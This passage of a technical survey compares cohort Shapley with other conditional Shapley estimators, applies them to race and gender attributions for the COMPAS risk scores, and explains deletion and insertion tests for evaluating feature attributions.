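| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *x*₁ + 10(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 5.5 | −5 | 1/4 |

The marginal values differ because the models differ on the hybrid inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which describe people who are not in the data. In the last row, the district's marginal value is eleven times the difference to be explained. Cohort Shapley always gives identical variables equal shares, whichever model or random seed produced the predictions, and Mase and colleagues count this as an advantage.

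The same stability hides how the two models differ on new applicants. If a minority applicant from another district applies next year, the model *x*₁ will accept her and the model *x*₂ will refuse her. Janzing and colleagues' method distinguishes the two models in advance, which no method that relies only on recorded predictions can do.

In 2020, Hugh Chen and colleagues framed this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Marginal values are true to the model, including how it behaves for inputs that match no one on record. Cohort values describe how the four models treat the people on record, which is the same for all four. Someone repairing a model needs to know which variable it uses, but whether the lender refused a whole minority based on address or ethnicity matters much less to someone judging decisions already made.

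### Diluting a protected variable

Mase and colleagues report that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes the choice between the two kinds of method as a catch-22. Methods that change inputs may depend on impossible combinations of values, while methods that condition on known values need a distribution for the variables. Mase and colleagues concede that cohort Shapley does not avoid this problem, since its attributions depend on the similarity rule.

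Mase and colleagues repeat a warning from the same critique about the list of variables. If a protected variable and a related unprotected one are both on the list, they share the credit, and the protected one can look less important than it is.

In the lender's case, the credit minority membership gets depends on how many variables on the list match it. If it is the only variable, it gets the whole 1/2. With the district added, it gets 1/4. Suppose the analyst also adds the applicant's school, and everyone in the district went to one school that nobody else attended. Each of the three variables then gets 1/6. With ten such variables in all, minority membership would get 1/20 and might not appear in a summary, even though the lender treats the minority the same way throughout.

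A lender who wanted to hide a problem could therefore add variables to the list to shrink the protected variable's attribution. One safeguard is to compute the attribution with the protected variable alone. Under an equality rule, this is the average prediction for the target's group minus the average for everyone, so the choice of other variables can't shrink it. But this gap reflects everything that differs between the groups, including factors a lender may legitimately consider.

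Comparing the attributions for predictions and outcomes can help distinguish these cases. Suppose that everyone in the district defaults and nobody else does. The model then makes no errors, so every attribution for the residual (the actual outcome minus the prediction) is zero. Suppose instead that half the applicants in each place default. Minority membership gets 0 for the outcome and 1/4 for the prediction, so it gets −1/4 for the residual. The model predicts more defaults among minority applicants than occur.

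### Race and the COMPAS scores

Mase and colleagues applied this comparison to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending and does not use race as an input. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White ones to have received a high-risk rating, and White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have received a low-risk rating.

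ProPublica's data cover 6,172 defendants awaiting trial in Broward County. Mase and colleagues kept the 5,278 who were Black or White and used five variables:

| Variable | Groups |
|---|---|
| Race | Black, White |
| Gender | Male, female |
| Age | Under 25, 25–45, over 45 |
| Prior arrests | 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, more than 10 |
| Current charge | Felony, not a felony |

These groups have 120 possible combinations, with an average of about 44 defendants each, so small cohorts are less of a problem here than in the Boston data. With five variables there are only 32 cohorts per defendant, so the researchers could compute the values exactly.

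COMPAS sorts defendants into ten risk levels. Following an earlier study by Alexandra Chouldechova, Mase and colleagues coded levels 5 to 10 as predicting reoffending (1) and levels 1 to 4 as predicting no reoffending (0). A defendant counted as having reoffended if the police arrested him or her for another crime within two years.

These are the average attributions for race and gender in Mase and colleagues' 2021 paper:

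| Quantity explained | Race, Black defendants | Race, White defendants | Gender, men | Gender, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reoffending | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Actual reoffending | 0.032 | −0.048 | 0.021 | −0.085 |
| Actual minus predicted | −0.035 | 0.054 | 0.020 | −0.083 |
| False positive | 0.022 | −0.033 | −0.011 | 0.044 |
| False negative | −0.014 | 0.021 | 0.010 | −0.039 |

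Their 2023 article gives −0.036 and −0.082 where the third row has −0.035 and −0.083.

Learning that a defendant is Black raises the expected prediction by 6.7 percentage points on average, but raises the expected rate of actual reoffending by only 3.2. The residual effect, actual minus predicted, is about −3.5 points. By this measure, Black defendants reoffend less than the tool predicts and White defendants reoffend more. Learning a defendant's race raised the expected prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant.

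Gender, by contrast, has almost no effect on the predictions, even though women reoffend considerably less than men. The tool therefore overestimates women's risk by about 8 points, a larger error than either race effect. A variable can matter to a model's errors because the predictions reflect it too little as well as too much.

Because Cohort Shapley values are additive, they can be broken down by race and gender together. The race effect on predictions is stronger among men (0.072 for Black men and −0.112 for White men) than among women (0.045 for Black women and −0.065 for White women). For Black women, the race and gender effects on the residual are both negative and add up to about −0.11, so the tool overestimates their risk the most. An average over all women would not show this, because the race effects for Black and White women nearly cancel.

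### How much of the gap goes to race

The efficiency axiom requires the five attributions for a group to add up to the group's average minus the overall average. For predictions, this gap is 0.098 for Black defendants and −0.148 for White defendants. Race gets about two thirds of the gap in each case, and prior arrests and age get most of the rest. If the analysis had included only race, race would have received the whole gap.

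Whether two thirds is too low depends on how one views the other variables. Someone who considers arrest history a fair basis for a risk score will want it to have its own share, but someone who thinks police arrest Black people more readily will see it as another route by which race enters the score, and will think that giving it a share understates the influence of race. The second view also casts doubt on the outcome data, since "actual reoffending" is measured by arrests.

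COMPAS doesn't use race. One likely reason race gets so much credit anyway is that the tool uses variables missing from the Broward County records. Even after we know a defendant's age, gender, charge and prior arrests, race can carry information about those missing variables.

The attributions also differ from plain group averages. Mase and colleagues report −0.035 and 0.054 a second time, as the average residuals of Black and White defendants, but these averages are inconsistent with their own tables. The five attributions for the residual add up to −0.044 for Black defendants and 0.069 for White defendants, so the two averages must be about 0.113 apart, and the reported ones are only 0.089 apart. They seem to have repeated the race attributions by mistake, which understates the difference in errors between the groups.

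Mase and colleagues used 1,000 draws of the Bayesian bootstrap and found that the average effect of race on the residual was clearly negative for Black defendants and clearly positive for White defendants, among both men and women. The values for individual defendants were much less certain.

### False positives

Mase and colleagues analysed false positives, the defendants whom the tool wrongly rated high risk, in two ways.

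The first, which codes these defendants as 1 and everyone else as 0, produced the fourth row of the earlier table. Being Black raised the chance of a false positive by 2.2 points on average, but race slightly raised the chance for a few White defendants and lowered it for a few Black ones. The defendants they examined more closely included two women, one Black and one White, both under 25, charged with a felony, and with four to six prior arrests.

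A false positive in this calculation requires both a high rating and no new arrest. A larger share of the Black defendants reoffended, so a smaller share could become false positives, and this partly hides any tendency to rate them too high. Mase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the defendants who had not reoffended, and explained the predictions within that group. The race values of Black and White defendants then separated clearly, and the disadvantage for Black defendants was larger.

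Averaging the residual can also hide errors, because a false positive counts as −1 and a false negative as 1. If a tool wrongly flagged a hundred people in a group and wrongly cleared another hundred, their residuals would average zero. Reporting false positives separately avoids this.

### Fairness measures that conflict

ProPublica's critics disputed the relevance of its error rates more than the rates themselves. According to Mase and colleagues, two teams disagreed with the finding of bias in 2016, one that included Anthony Flores and another that included Northpointe's William Dieterich. ProPublica had compared how the tool rated people with the same outcome, while the critics wanted to compare how many people with the same rating reoffended.

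Both comparisons sound reasonable, but a tool can rarely pass both. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. Chouldechova showed that these always satisfy

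FPR = [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] × [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that 50% of one group reoffend and 40% of another. In both groups, 60% of those rated high risk reoffend, and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders. The formula gives a false positive rate of 47% in the first group and 31% in the second. People who would not reoffend are therefore more likely to be rated high risk if they belong to the first group, even though a high rating means the same thing in both. Equalising the false positive rates would require changing either the 60% or the 30% for at least one group.

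Black and White defendants in Broward County reoffended at different rates, so ProPublica and its critics could both describe the data correctly. Cohort Shapley can attribute the predictions, the residuals or either kind of error to race, but it does not resolve the conflict, because the analyst has to decide which of these matters. Mase and colleagues decline to say which definition of fairness is best.

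### What a large race effect leaves open

Critics also doubt that these data are suitable for judging COMPAS. Flores and colleagues questioned whether Northpointe had designed the tool for defendants awaiting trial. Mase and colleagues themselves call the data "likely inadequate" for assessing the tool's true merits, and say they used the data because they are a well-known benchmark. They do not conclude whether COMPAS is fair, and they had no data for comparing it with human judges.

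Missing variables are the most serious difficulty. Mase and colleagues warn that accounting for one could change the size of an effect or even its sign. Sarah Tan and colleagues found signs of racial bias by comparing a readable model of the scores with a readable model of actual reoffending. They declined to attribute these signs to COMPAS because the tool's variables differ from those in the public records.

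According to Mase and colleagues' summary, Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker reached a different conclusion in 2020, finding no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. Rudin's team also found that a model using only age would show the same racial differences in false positives and false negatives.

This is consistent with the cohort values, which count any information that race carries, including information about age and past arrests. But it limits what an auditor can infer from them. Race would receive some credit in a model based only on age if the Black defendants were younger on average, whether or not anyone had chosen age for that reason. Redlining is deliberate, and an attribution contains no evidence of intent. Mase and colleagues also caution that a large value for a protected variable does not by itself prove redlining. An investigator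 would still have to find out which inputs carry the information about race, whether they predict the outcome equally well for both groups, and why the developer included them.

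## Other methods that respect dependence between variables

Every form of conditional Shapley needs the average prediction for people who share some of the target's values, but few people may share them, especially when several values are known. Cohort Shapley averages the predictions for whatever matches exist. Most other methods fit a statistical model to the whole data set and use it to estimate what the average would be with more matches.

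Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, a software package that collects many of these estimators, which they sort into two kinds. Some draw plausible values for the unknown variables, run the model on the completed inputs and average the predictions. Others use regression to predict the model's output from the known variables alone.

### Filling in the unknown variables

In 2021, Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed three ways of drawing the unknown values. The simplest is to assume that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, which requires estimating only the variables' means and covariances. Suppose that two variables have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the target has *x*₁ = 2. For this target, *x*₂ has a conditional mean of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a conditional variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the model multiplies the two variables, the average prediction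 is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. Marginal Shapley would draw *x*₂ from its overall distribution, giving an average prediction of 0.

Variables such as income are rarely normally distributed. The second estimator, a Gaussian copula, converts each variable to a normal scale according to its ranks, draws the unknown values on that scale, and converts them back. The drawn incomes then follow the recorded distribution of incomes. But the method still assumes that variables depend on each other in the way jointly normal variables do. Unless some variables are perfectly correlated, such a distribution gives every combination of values some probability. It therefore cannot rule out combinations that are absent from the data, such as Boston neighbourhoods with both high crime and large lots.

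The third estimator, based on a kernel, is the closest to cohort Shapley. It measures how far each training observation is from the target on the known variables, and gives nearer observations a larger weight *w*ᵢ. It typically keeps the heaviest observations until they account for 95% of the total weight. The estimated average is

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *f*(**x**ₜ,ᵤ:**x**ᵢ,₋ᵤ) / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

The kernel estimator runs the model on a hybrid of the target's known values and the neighbour's other values, whereas cohort Shapley would use the neighbour's own prediction, *f*(**x**ᵢ). These hybrids are less extreme than those of marginal Shapley because the two observations are similar, but they can still be impossible. If the target's minimum blood oxygen is 95, and a neighbour has a minimum of 94 and an average of 94.5, the hybrid has a minimum of 95 and an average of 94.5.

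More flexible estimators learn the shape of the dependence from the data. One method fits a decision tree for each subset of known variables. The tree sorts the observations into groups, and the method draws the unknown values from the target's group. This requires 2^*d* − 2 trees. In 2020, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed using a generative model, which learns to produce artificial data resembling the real data. Olsen and colleagues applied a later generative model, a neural network called VAEAC, to Shapley values in 2022. During training, the program hides some of the variables and adjusts the network until it can reproduce them. A single network can then fill in any subset. However, its artificial rows may include combinations that cannot occur, and an analyst has no list of possible combinations to check them against.

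### Predicting the model's output

The average prediction given the known variables is the guess at the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. An analyst can therefore regress the recorded predictions *f*(**x**ᵢ) on the variables in *u* alone, and the regression's output for the target estimates this average. This approach creates no hybrid inputs and does not require access to the model.

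Cohort Shapley also fits this description. It uses the mean of the target's cohort, which is the constant with the smallest total squared error, so a regression that fits one constant to that cohort gives the same number. Other regressions also use observations outside the cohort. This makes their estimates more stable when the cohort is small, but the estimates can be wrong if the regression assumes the wrong shape. For example, if scores jump at age 25, a straight line fitted to everyone's ages and scores will give a poor estimate for 24-year-olds.

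A separate regression for each subset again means 2^*d* − 2 fits. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) speeds this up for linear regression. The equations for a smaller regression are the full regression's equations with the dropped variables' rows and columns deleted, so a program can assemble the equations for every subset and solve them together. Aanes reports that this is as accurate as the one-at-a-time method in shapr and takes minutes or seconds instead of hours. In one case the program fitted over two million regressions within minutes. The speed does not help if the relationship is far from linear.

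Frye and colleagues' second proposal was a surrogate, a single model that handles all subsets of variables. Each training row contains some of an observation's variables, with a marker in place of the others, and the surrogate learns to predict the original model's prediction. In shapr, extra columns record which variables are missing. With three variables, each observation becomes six training rows, and with 14 it becomes 16,382, so analysts may have to train on a sample of the rows. Hama and colleagues did not try a surrogate on their 1,024 chemical variables because it was unclear how to train one network to replace 2^1024 different models.

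### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, works only for models made of decision trees. It uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values without going through every subset of variables. It has two versions, which use different value functions.

The path-dependent version follows the target's branch wherever a tree splits on a known variable. At a split on an unknown variable, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training observations that went that way. The estimate is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches. This version creates no hybrid inputs and requires no choices from the user. It is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values, but Jullum and colleagues warn that it is often severely biased.

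The lender's model that predicts default for everyone in one district shows how the bias arises. As a tree, it splits only on district. Suppose we know only that the applicant belongs to the minority. Because the tree doesn't split on minority membership, path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches and gets an average prediction of 1/2. The correct conditional average is 1, because every minority applicant lives in the district. The method therefore assigns 1/2 to district and 0 to minority membership, although the correct conditional Shapley values are 1/4 each.

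The interventional version replaces the target's unknown values with those of background observations and runs the resulting hybrids through the trees. It computes marginal Shapley values, so it does not respect dependence between variables at all. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases of the software use this version by default.

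### A model pretrained on tables

The separate-regression approach works best with an accurate regression method that runs quickly on each of the many subsets. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tried TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a table with known outcomes and the rows to predict, TabPFN produces predictions without further training. For each subset *u*, Olsen and Christensen supplied only the columns in *u*, with the explained model's predictions as the outcomes.

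They first ran a simulation in which they could calculate the true Shapley values, using eight normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring ones. The outcome combined cosines of the variables with two interactions. They fitted a smooth model to 1,000 observations and explained 250 others. Methods that assume normal data were the most accurate, as expected, but they became notably worse when the data followed another distribution. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and it was more accurate than the generative ones at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. By default, it averages eight passes through the network. A single pass was about as accurate and cut the total time from 210 seconds to 64.

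The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen used a score that Frye and colleagues had proposed. It is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated average prediction given a subset of the variables, averaged over all test observations and all subsets except the empty and full ones. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect method does not score zero. If the model is *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the correct average given *x*₁ differs from the prediction by *x*₂, so its expected squared error is 1. This unavoidable error is the same for every method, so scores can be compared between methods, but a single score does not show how close a method is to the truth. The score also measures errors in the estimated averages, some of which may cancel in the Shapley values. In simulations, however,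 Olsen and colleagues found that methods with low scores also tended to give accurate Shapley values.

The competitors included the estimators of Aas and colleagues, VAEAC, and regressions ranging from straight lines to boosted trees. The table compares the best TabPFN version using separate fits with a strong competitor on four data sets:

| Data | Variables | Model explained | Score if we ignore dependence | Strong competitor | TabPFN |
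|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical variables | 7 | Projection pursuit | 8.679 | Projection pursuit: 1.169, 2 minutes | 1.135, 2 minutes |
| Abalone, all variables | 8 | Projection pursuit | 9.144 | VAEAC: 1.180, 12 hours | 1.142, 4 minutes |
| Diabetes | 10 | Partial least squares | 0.196 | Linear regression: 0.126, 2 seconds | 0.125, 12 minutes |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | Random forest: 0.071, 9 hours | 0.129, 29 minutes |

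Projection pursuit regression adds up smooth curves, each fitted to a weighted sum of the variables. Partial least squares is a form of linear regression. On the fifth data set, Adult, with 14 variables and 30,000 training rows, TabPFN scored slightly worse than tree-based regressions but took three days instead of 35 days.

TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the competitors on ordinary processors, so the times are not directly comparable. The time saved also depends on the competitor. On the full abalone data, projection pursuit regression took under four minutes to score 1.185, almost as good as VAEAC's score after 12 hours. On the diabetes data, linear regression took two seconds to come within 0.001 of TabPFN's score.

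Olsen and Christensen write in their abstract that where TabPFN is not the best method, it is "only marginally worse", but their wine results contradict this. TabPFN's versions scored between 0.129 and 0.145 (lower is better), about twice the 0.071 of random forest regression, and the worst version did no better than ignoring dependence. The researchers attribute TabPFN's weaker results to the model being explained, a random forest, whose predictions jump at thresholds, whereas TabPFN suits smooth functions. They repeat earlier advice to choose a regression that resembles that model. An outside auditor of a secret model like COMPAS may not know which regression that is.

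TabPFN did worse as a surrogate. When the researchers marked the unknown columns as missing, it was among the weakest methods, probably because its synthetic training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding examples of each pattern of missing columns helped, but the researchers kept to TabPFN's limit of 50,000 rows. That allows about 400 examples per subset when there are seven variables in total, but only three when there are 14.

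### Confidence intervals for global importance

The estimates also depend on which observations happen to be in the data. According to Gnasso, the available software does not provide confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional Shapley importance. Coverage is the proportion of intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. In a September 2026 paper, Gnasso proposes intervals with established coverage for global importance.

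The method measures how much the expected squared error in guessing *f*(**x**) falls as each variable becomes known. The error that remains and the variance explained always add up to the same total, so the result equals the Shapley effects. The estimator has five steps, with these default settings:

1. Split the observations into three groups, and for each group fit a Gaussian copula to the other two.
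2. Take 30 random orders of the variables. For each observation and each set of known variables along an order, draw 20 sets of values for the unknown ones from the copula and run the model on them.
3. Divide the 20 predictions into two batches of ten, with averages *a* and *b*, and estimate the squared error as (*f*(**x**) − *a*)(*f*(**x**) − *b*).
4. For each variable, average the fall in this error over the orders and then over the observations.
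5. Divide the standard deviation across observations by √*n* to get the standard error, and extend the 95% interval 1.96 standard errors to each side.

The two batches in step 3 remove a bias. If the predictions have a variance of 4, an average of 20 of them has a variance of 0.2, and squaring its difference from *f*(**x**) makes the error too large by 0.2 on average. The random errors in *a* and *b* are independent, so their product averages zero.

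Gnasso's proof of correct coverage assumes that the error in the copula shrinks faster than *n*^(−1/4), a rate Gnasso does not derive. It also requires continuous variables with a density bounded away from zero on a bounded range. This rules out yes-or-no variables and, strictly, the normal variables in Gnasso's own simulations. If the true dependence does not fit the chosen kind of copula, the interval is centred on the wrong value. Gnasso gives an upper limit for this error, which grows with the mismatch between the true copula and the one used.

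With 500 observations of five independent variables, between 91% and 96% of the intervals contained the true value. When two variables were correlated, their intervals did worse:

| Dependence between *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Coverage for *x*₁ | Coverage for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% |
| Correlation 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| Correlation 0.9 | 73% | 68% |
| A kind the Gaussian copula cannot represent | 80% | 88% |

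The first row comes from the simulation with all variables independent. In a separate run at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for *x*₁ fell from 76% with 500 observations to 46% with 2,000. Gnasso attributes this drop to the difficulty of estimating one variable's distribution given another that nearly determines it, and recommends reporting a joint importance for such variables.

The small number of random orders may be a simpler explanation. The model was 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃, and *x*₁ explains 8.41 units of variance if it comes before *x*₂ but only 0.76 if it comes after. Among 30 random orders, one of these two arrangements will usually be more common by chance. If all the observations in a group share the same 30 orders, as Gnasso's formula suggests, this imbalance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.40, which more data cannot reduce. The actual standard deviation levelled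 off at 0.46, while the calculated standard error fell to 0.15. If this explanation is right, using many more orders would largely correct the intervals.

The intervals apply to a variable's importance over a whole population, so they would not help the refused loan applicant. The Bayesian bootstrap for cohort Shapley gives a range for one person's attributions, but it has a weakness with small cohorts.

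### How cohort Shapley compares

| Method | Recorded inputs only | Needs the model itself | Second fitted model | Work for exact values | Choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | Yes | No | None | 2^*d* cohort means | Similarity rule for each variable |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Yes | Yes, the trees | None | Not exponential | None |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | No | Yes, the trees | None | Not exponential | Background data |
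| Kernel estimator | No | Yes | Covariances and weights | 2^*d* weighted averages | Kernel width and cut-off |
| Gaussian and copula | No | Yes | A distribution | 2^*d* sets of draws | Distribution and number of draws |
| Generative model | No | Yes | A neural network | 2^*d* sets of draws | Network design and training |
| Separate regressions | Yes | No | One per subset | 2^*d* fits | Type of regression |
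| Surrogate | Yes | No | One for all subsets | 2^*d* predictions | Type of model and training |

In 2023, Mase and colleagues compared eight methods on nine properties, which they chose themselves and worded so that having each one counts as desirable. Cohort Shapley has seven of the nine, and TreeSHAP comes second with five. The nine do not include some properties that cohort Shapley lacks, such as giving no credit to unused variables or being able to explain an input unlike any in the data.

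Several entries in the table are doubtful. It has a single column for TreeSHAP and lists it as using only real observations and needing no user input, but both are true only of the path-dependent version. It also lists the method of Aas and colleagues as unable to credit unused variables. But Gnasso applied their copula method to a model that did not use *x*₂, which had a correlation of 0.8 with a variable the model did use, and found significant importance for *x*₂ in all 60 simulations.

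The table's entries for computation time favour the competing methods. The table lists KernelSHAP as not needing exponential time for exact computation, but KernelSHAP needs all 2^*d* subsets to be exact. If sampling subsets is enough to qualify, cohort Shapley also qualifies.

A larger table by Hama and colleagues contradicts the first table about Frye and colleagues' generative method. According to the first table, the method uses unobserved inputs and needs less than exponential computation. According to the larger one, it uses only real observations and needs exponential computation. The first table seems right about the inputs, since the method runs the model on generated values, and the larger one seems right about the computation needed for exact values.

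Neither table includes separate regressions, which share two of cohort Shapley's main advantages. They use only recorded inputs and predictions, so an auditor could apply them to COMPAS. A linear regression is also not a black box, although most people would not read thousands of them. Cohort Shapley's remaining advantage is that people can debate its similarity rules one variable at a time.

Hama and colleagues made a direct numerical comparison using the CERN collision data. They modified the kernel estimator of Aas and colleagues to average recorded predictions instead of predictions for hybrids. They then scored it by the area between the curves, as they did cohort Shapley:

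| Score based on | Cohort Shapley | Modified kernel estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort means, insertion | 10.21 | 6.57 |
| Cohort means, deletion | 9.18 | 5.87 |
| Hybrid inputs, insertion | 5.81 | 8.76 |
| Hybrid inputs, deletion | 5.88 | 9.26 |

Cohort Shapley did best only on the scores that favour cohort-based methods, so the comparison does not show which method estimates the conditional averages better. Frye and colleagues' score could help determine this, but Olsen and Christensen did not include cohort Shapley among the methods they compared.

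## Deletion and insertion tests

There is no record of correct attributions to check an explanation against. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, say this is because the truth is inside the complex model people are trying to understand. But even being able to read the model would not settle which attributions are correct. The measles model is a table of four numbers, yet its attributions depended on the reference.

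Researchers therefore test whether changing the variables in the order the explanation ranks them moves the prediction quickly, as it should if the ranking is good. This agreement between an explanation and a model is usually called faithfulness, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure it in several ways that are not equivalent. One way is to check that the attributions add up to the difference they explain. Exact Shapley values always pass this check because of the efficiency axiom, so it cannot help researchers choose between value functions. Deletion and insertion tests can help with that choice because different value functions often rank the variables differently.

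### Pixels in order of importance

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two tests for image classifiers in *RISE*. A common way to judge an explanation was to check whether it highlighted the region a person had marked as the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a model might recognise a car partly by the road under it. An explanation that highlighted the road would then describe the model correctly but receive a lower score.

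The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important, according to the explanation.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to its predicted class.
3. Set the next few pixels in the ranking to zero, and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve (AUC).

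A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. A large area is good in this test.

The insertion test starts from a blurred image because adding pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead the model. If the pixels happen to form an oval, for example, the model may classify the image as a balloon. Blurring works badly for the deletion test because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

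Petsiuk and colleagues compared their own explanation method, RISE, with several others on two image classifiers, and RISE did best on both. On the widely used ResNet50, it scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. RISE rates a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. Both the method and the tests therefore hide parts of the image, which may have improved RISE's scores.

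### From images to regression

An image classifier usually gives the class a high probability for the original image and a low one once the image is blank. With predicted house prices, however, neither end of the curve needs to be near zero, the prediction can rise and fall in between, and the reference can be another real house.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted the tests to this setting. Both tests start from one observation and switch its variables, one at a time, to the values of a second observation, so no variable is removed. The insertion test first switches the variables that should raise the prediction most, according to the attributions, while the deletion test first switches those that should lower it most.

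The area between the curves (ABC) compares the prediction curve with a straight line from the first prediction to the last. The insertion score is the area under the curve minus the area under the line, and the deletion score is the reverse, so higher is better in both tests. The line is the same for every order of the variables, so including it doesn't change which order scores best.

Suppose a model is additive, the starting prediction is 0, and switching the three variables changes it by +3, +1 and −1. There are six possible orders:

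| Order of the changes | Predictions along the way | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| +3, +1, −1 | 0, 3, 4, 3 | 4 |
| +3, −1, +1 | 0, 3, 2, 3 | 2 |
| +1, +3, −1 | 0, 1, 4, 3 | 2 |
| +1, −1, +3 | 0, 1, 0, 3 | −2 |
| −1, +3, +1 | 0, −1, 2, 3 | −2 |
| −1, +1, +3 | 0, −1, 0, 3 | −4 |

In the first row, joining the points with straight segments gives areas of 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 for the three steps, or 8.5 in total. Subtracting the area under the line from 0 to 3, which is 4.5, leaves 4.

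Hama and colleagues instead define the AUC as the sum of the predictions, here 0 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and the line's area as (*d* + 1)/2 times the sum of the two end predictions, here 2 × 3 = 6. Both areas are larger than before by half the sum of the end predictions. This extra amount cancels when one area is subtracted from the other, so the score is again 4.

For any additive model, the insertion score is

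ABC = Σⱼ [ (*d* + 1)/2 − *j* ] × Δⱼ

where Δⱼ is the change made in position *j*. With three variables the weights are 1, 0 and −1, so the score is just the first change minus the last. The weights always add up to zero, which is why the scores average zero over all orders. An additive model also gives the same score for deletion as for insertion, if both use the same ranking.

The score has the units of the prediction. When the model predicts house prices, dividing the score by the number of variables gives an amount of money per variable.

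### Random orders when variables interact

A random order no longer averages zero when the variables interact. Let Δᵤ be the joint effect of the variables in *u* beyond the effects of all smaller groups within *u*. Hama and colleagues prove that the expected insertion score of a random order is

E(ABC) = −[ (*d* + 1)/2 ] Σᵤ [ (|*u*| − 1)/(|*u*| + 1) ] × Δᵤ

summing over every group *u* of one or more variables. Single variables drop out, because |*u*| − 1 is then zero. A positive interaction lowers the expected score, since it contributes nothing until the last variable in the group has changed.

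In the measles example, we can move from an unexposed, immune person to an exposed, non-immune person. The risk goes from 0 to 0.03 to 0.90 if exposure changes first, and from 0 to 0 to 0.90 if immunity changes first. The insertion scores are −0.42 and −0.45 respectively, so even the better order scores below zero. Their average is −0.435, which matches the formula for an interaction of 0.87.

The deletion scores of the same two orders are 0.42 and 0.45. The expected insertion and deletion scores of a random order add up to zero, whatever the interactions. Hama and colleagues therefore suggest adding the two scores when they rank methods differently. An insertion score means little without the score of random orders for comparison.

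### When the Shapley order is not the best

Ordering the variables by their Shapley values gives the highest score for additive models, where each variable's Shapley value is the change it causes. Hama and colleagues show that this ordering does not always give the highest score when variables interact.

In a version of their counterexample, variable 1 adds 3 to the prediction, variable 2 adds 2 and variable 3 adds 1. Variables 1 and 2 overlap, so together they add 3.5 instead of 5. Splitting the overlap equally gives Shapley values of 2.25, 1.25 and 1.

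| Order | Predictions along the way | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (by Shapley value) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 2.5 |

Variable 2 adds 2 if it comes before variable 1 and 0.5 if it comes after, and the Shapley value averages the two. When variable 1 comes first, the test uses only the 0.5, which is less than variable 3 adds. Hama and colleagues don't regard this difference as an error in either measure.

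Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the order with the best insertion score identifies the best subset of every size, provided that each best subset contains the next smaller one. In the example, the best single variable is 1 and the best pair is 1 and 3, so the order with the best score starts with 1, then 3. The condition can fail if, for example, two variables have no effect separately but a large effect together, because the best pair may then exclude the best single variable.

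The Shapley order gives the largest area under the curve for an important class of models with interactions. Suppose the prediction is *h*(*a*), where *a* is a sum of one term per variable and *h* is an increasing function. In logistic regression, for example, *h* turns a weighted sum into a probability. If switching variable 1 raises the sum by more than switching variable 2, it also leads to a higher prediction, whichever other variables have already changed. Variable 1 therefore has the larger Shapley value. If an order places variable 2 immediately before variable 1, swapping them raises one point on the curve and leaves the rest unchanged, so the area grows. Repeating such swaps leads to the Shapley order.

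The result also covers naive Bayes classifiers and loglinear models, and integrated gradients find the same best order if *h* is differentiable. In their paper on model-free importance, Hama and colleagues argue that because these simple models often perform well, complex models will often make similar predictions, so the ABC should be a useful guide. However, the curve depends on predictions at hybrid inputs, where models that agree on the real data can still differ, and this weakens the argument.

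### Houses in Bangalore and collisions at CERN

Hama and colleagues used the scores to compare six explanation methods, including KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and LIME, which appear in earlier sections. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network, comparing the network's activity for the target with its activity for the reference. It is roughly equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. The two simplest methods are the gradient, which is the slope of the prediction at the target, and input × gradient, which multiplies each slope by the variable's value.

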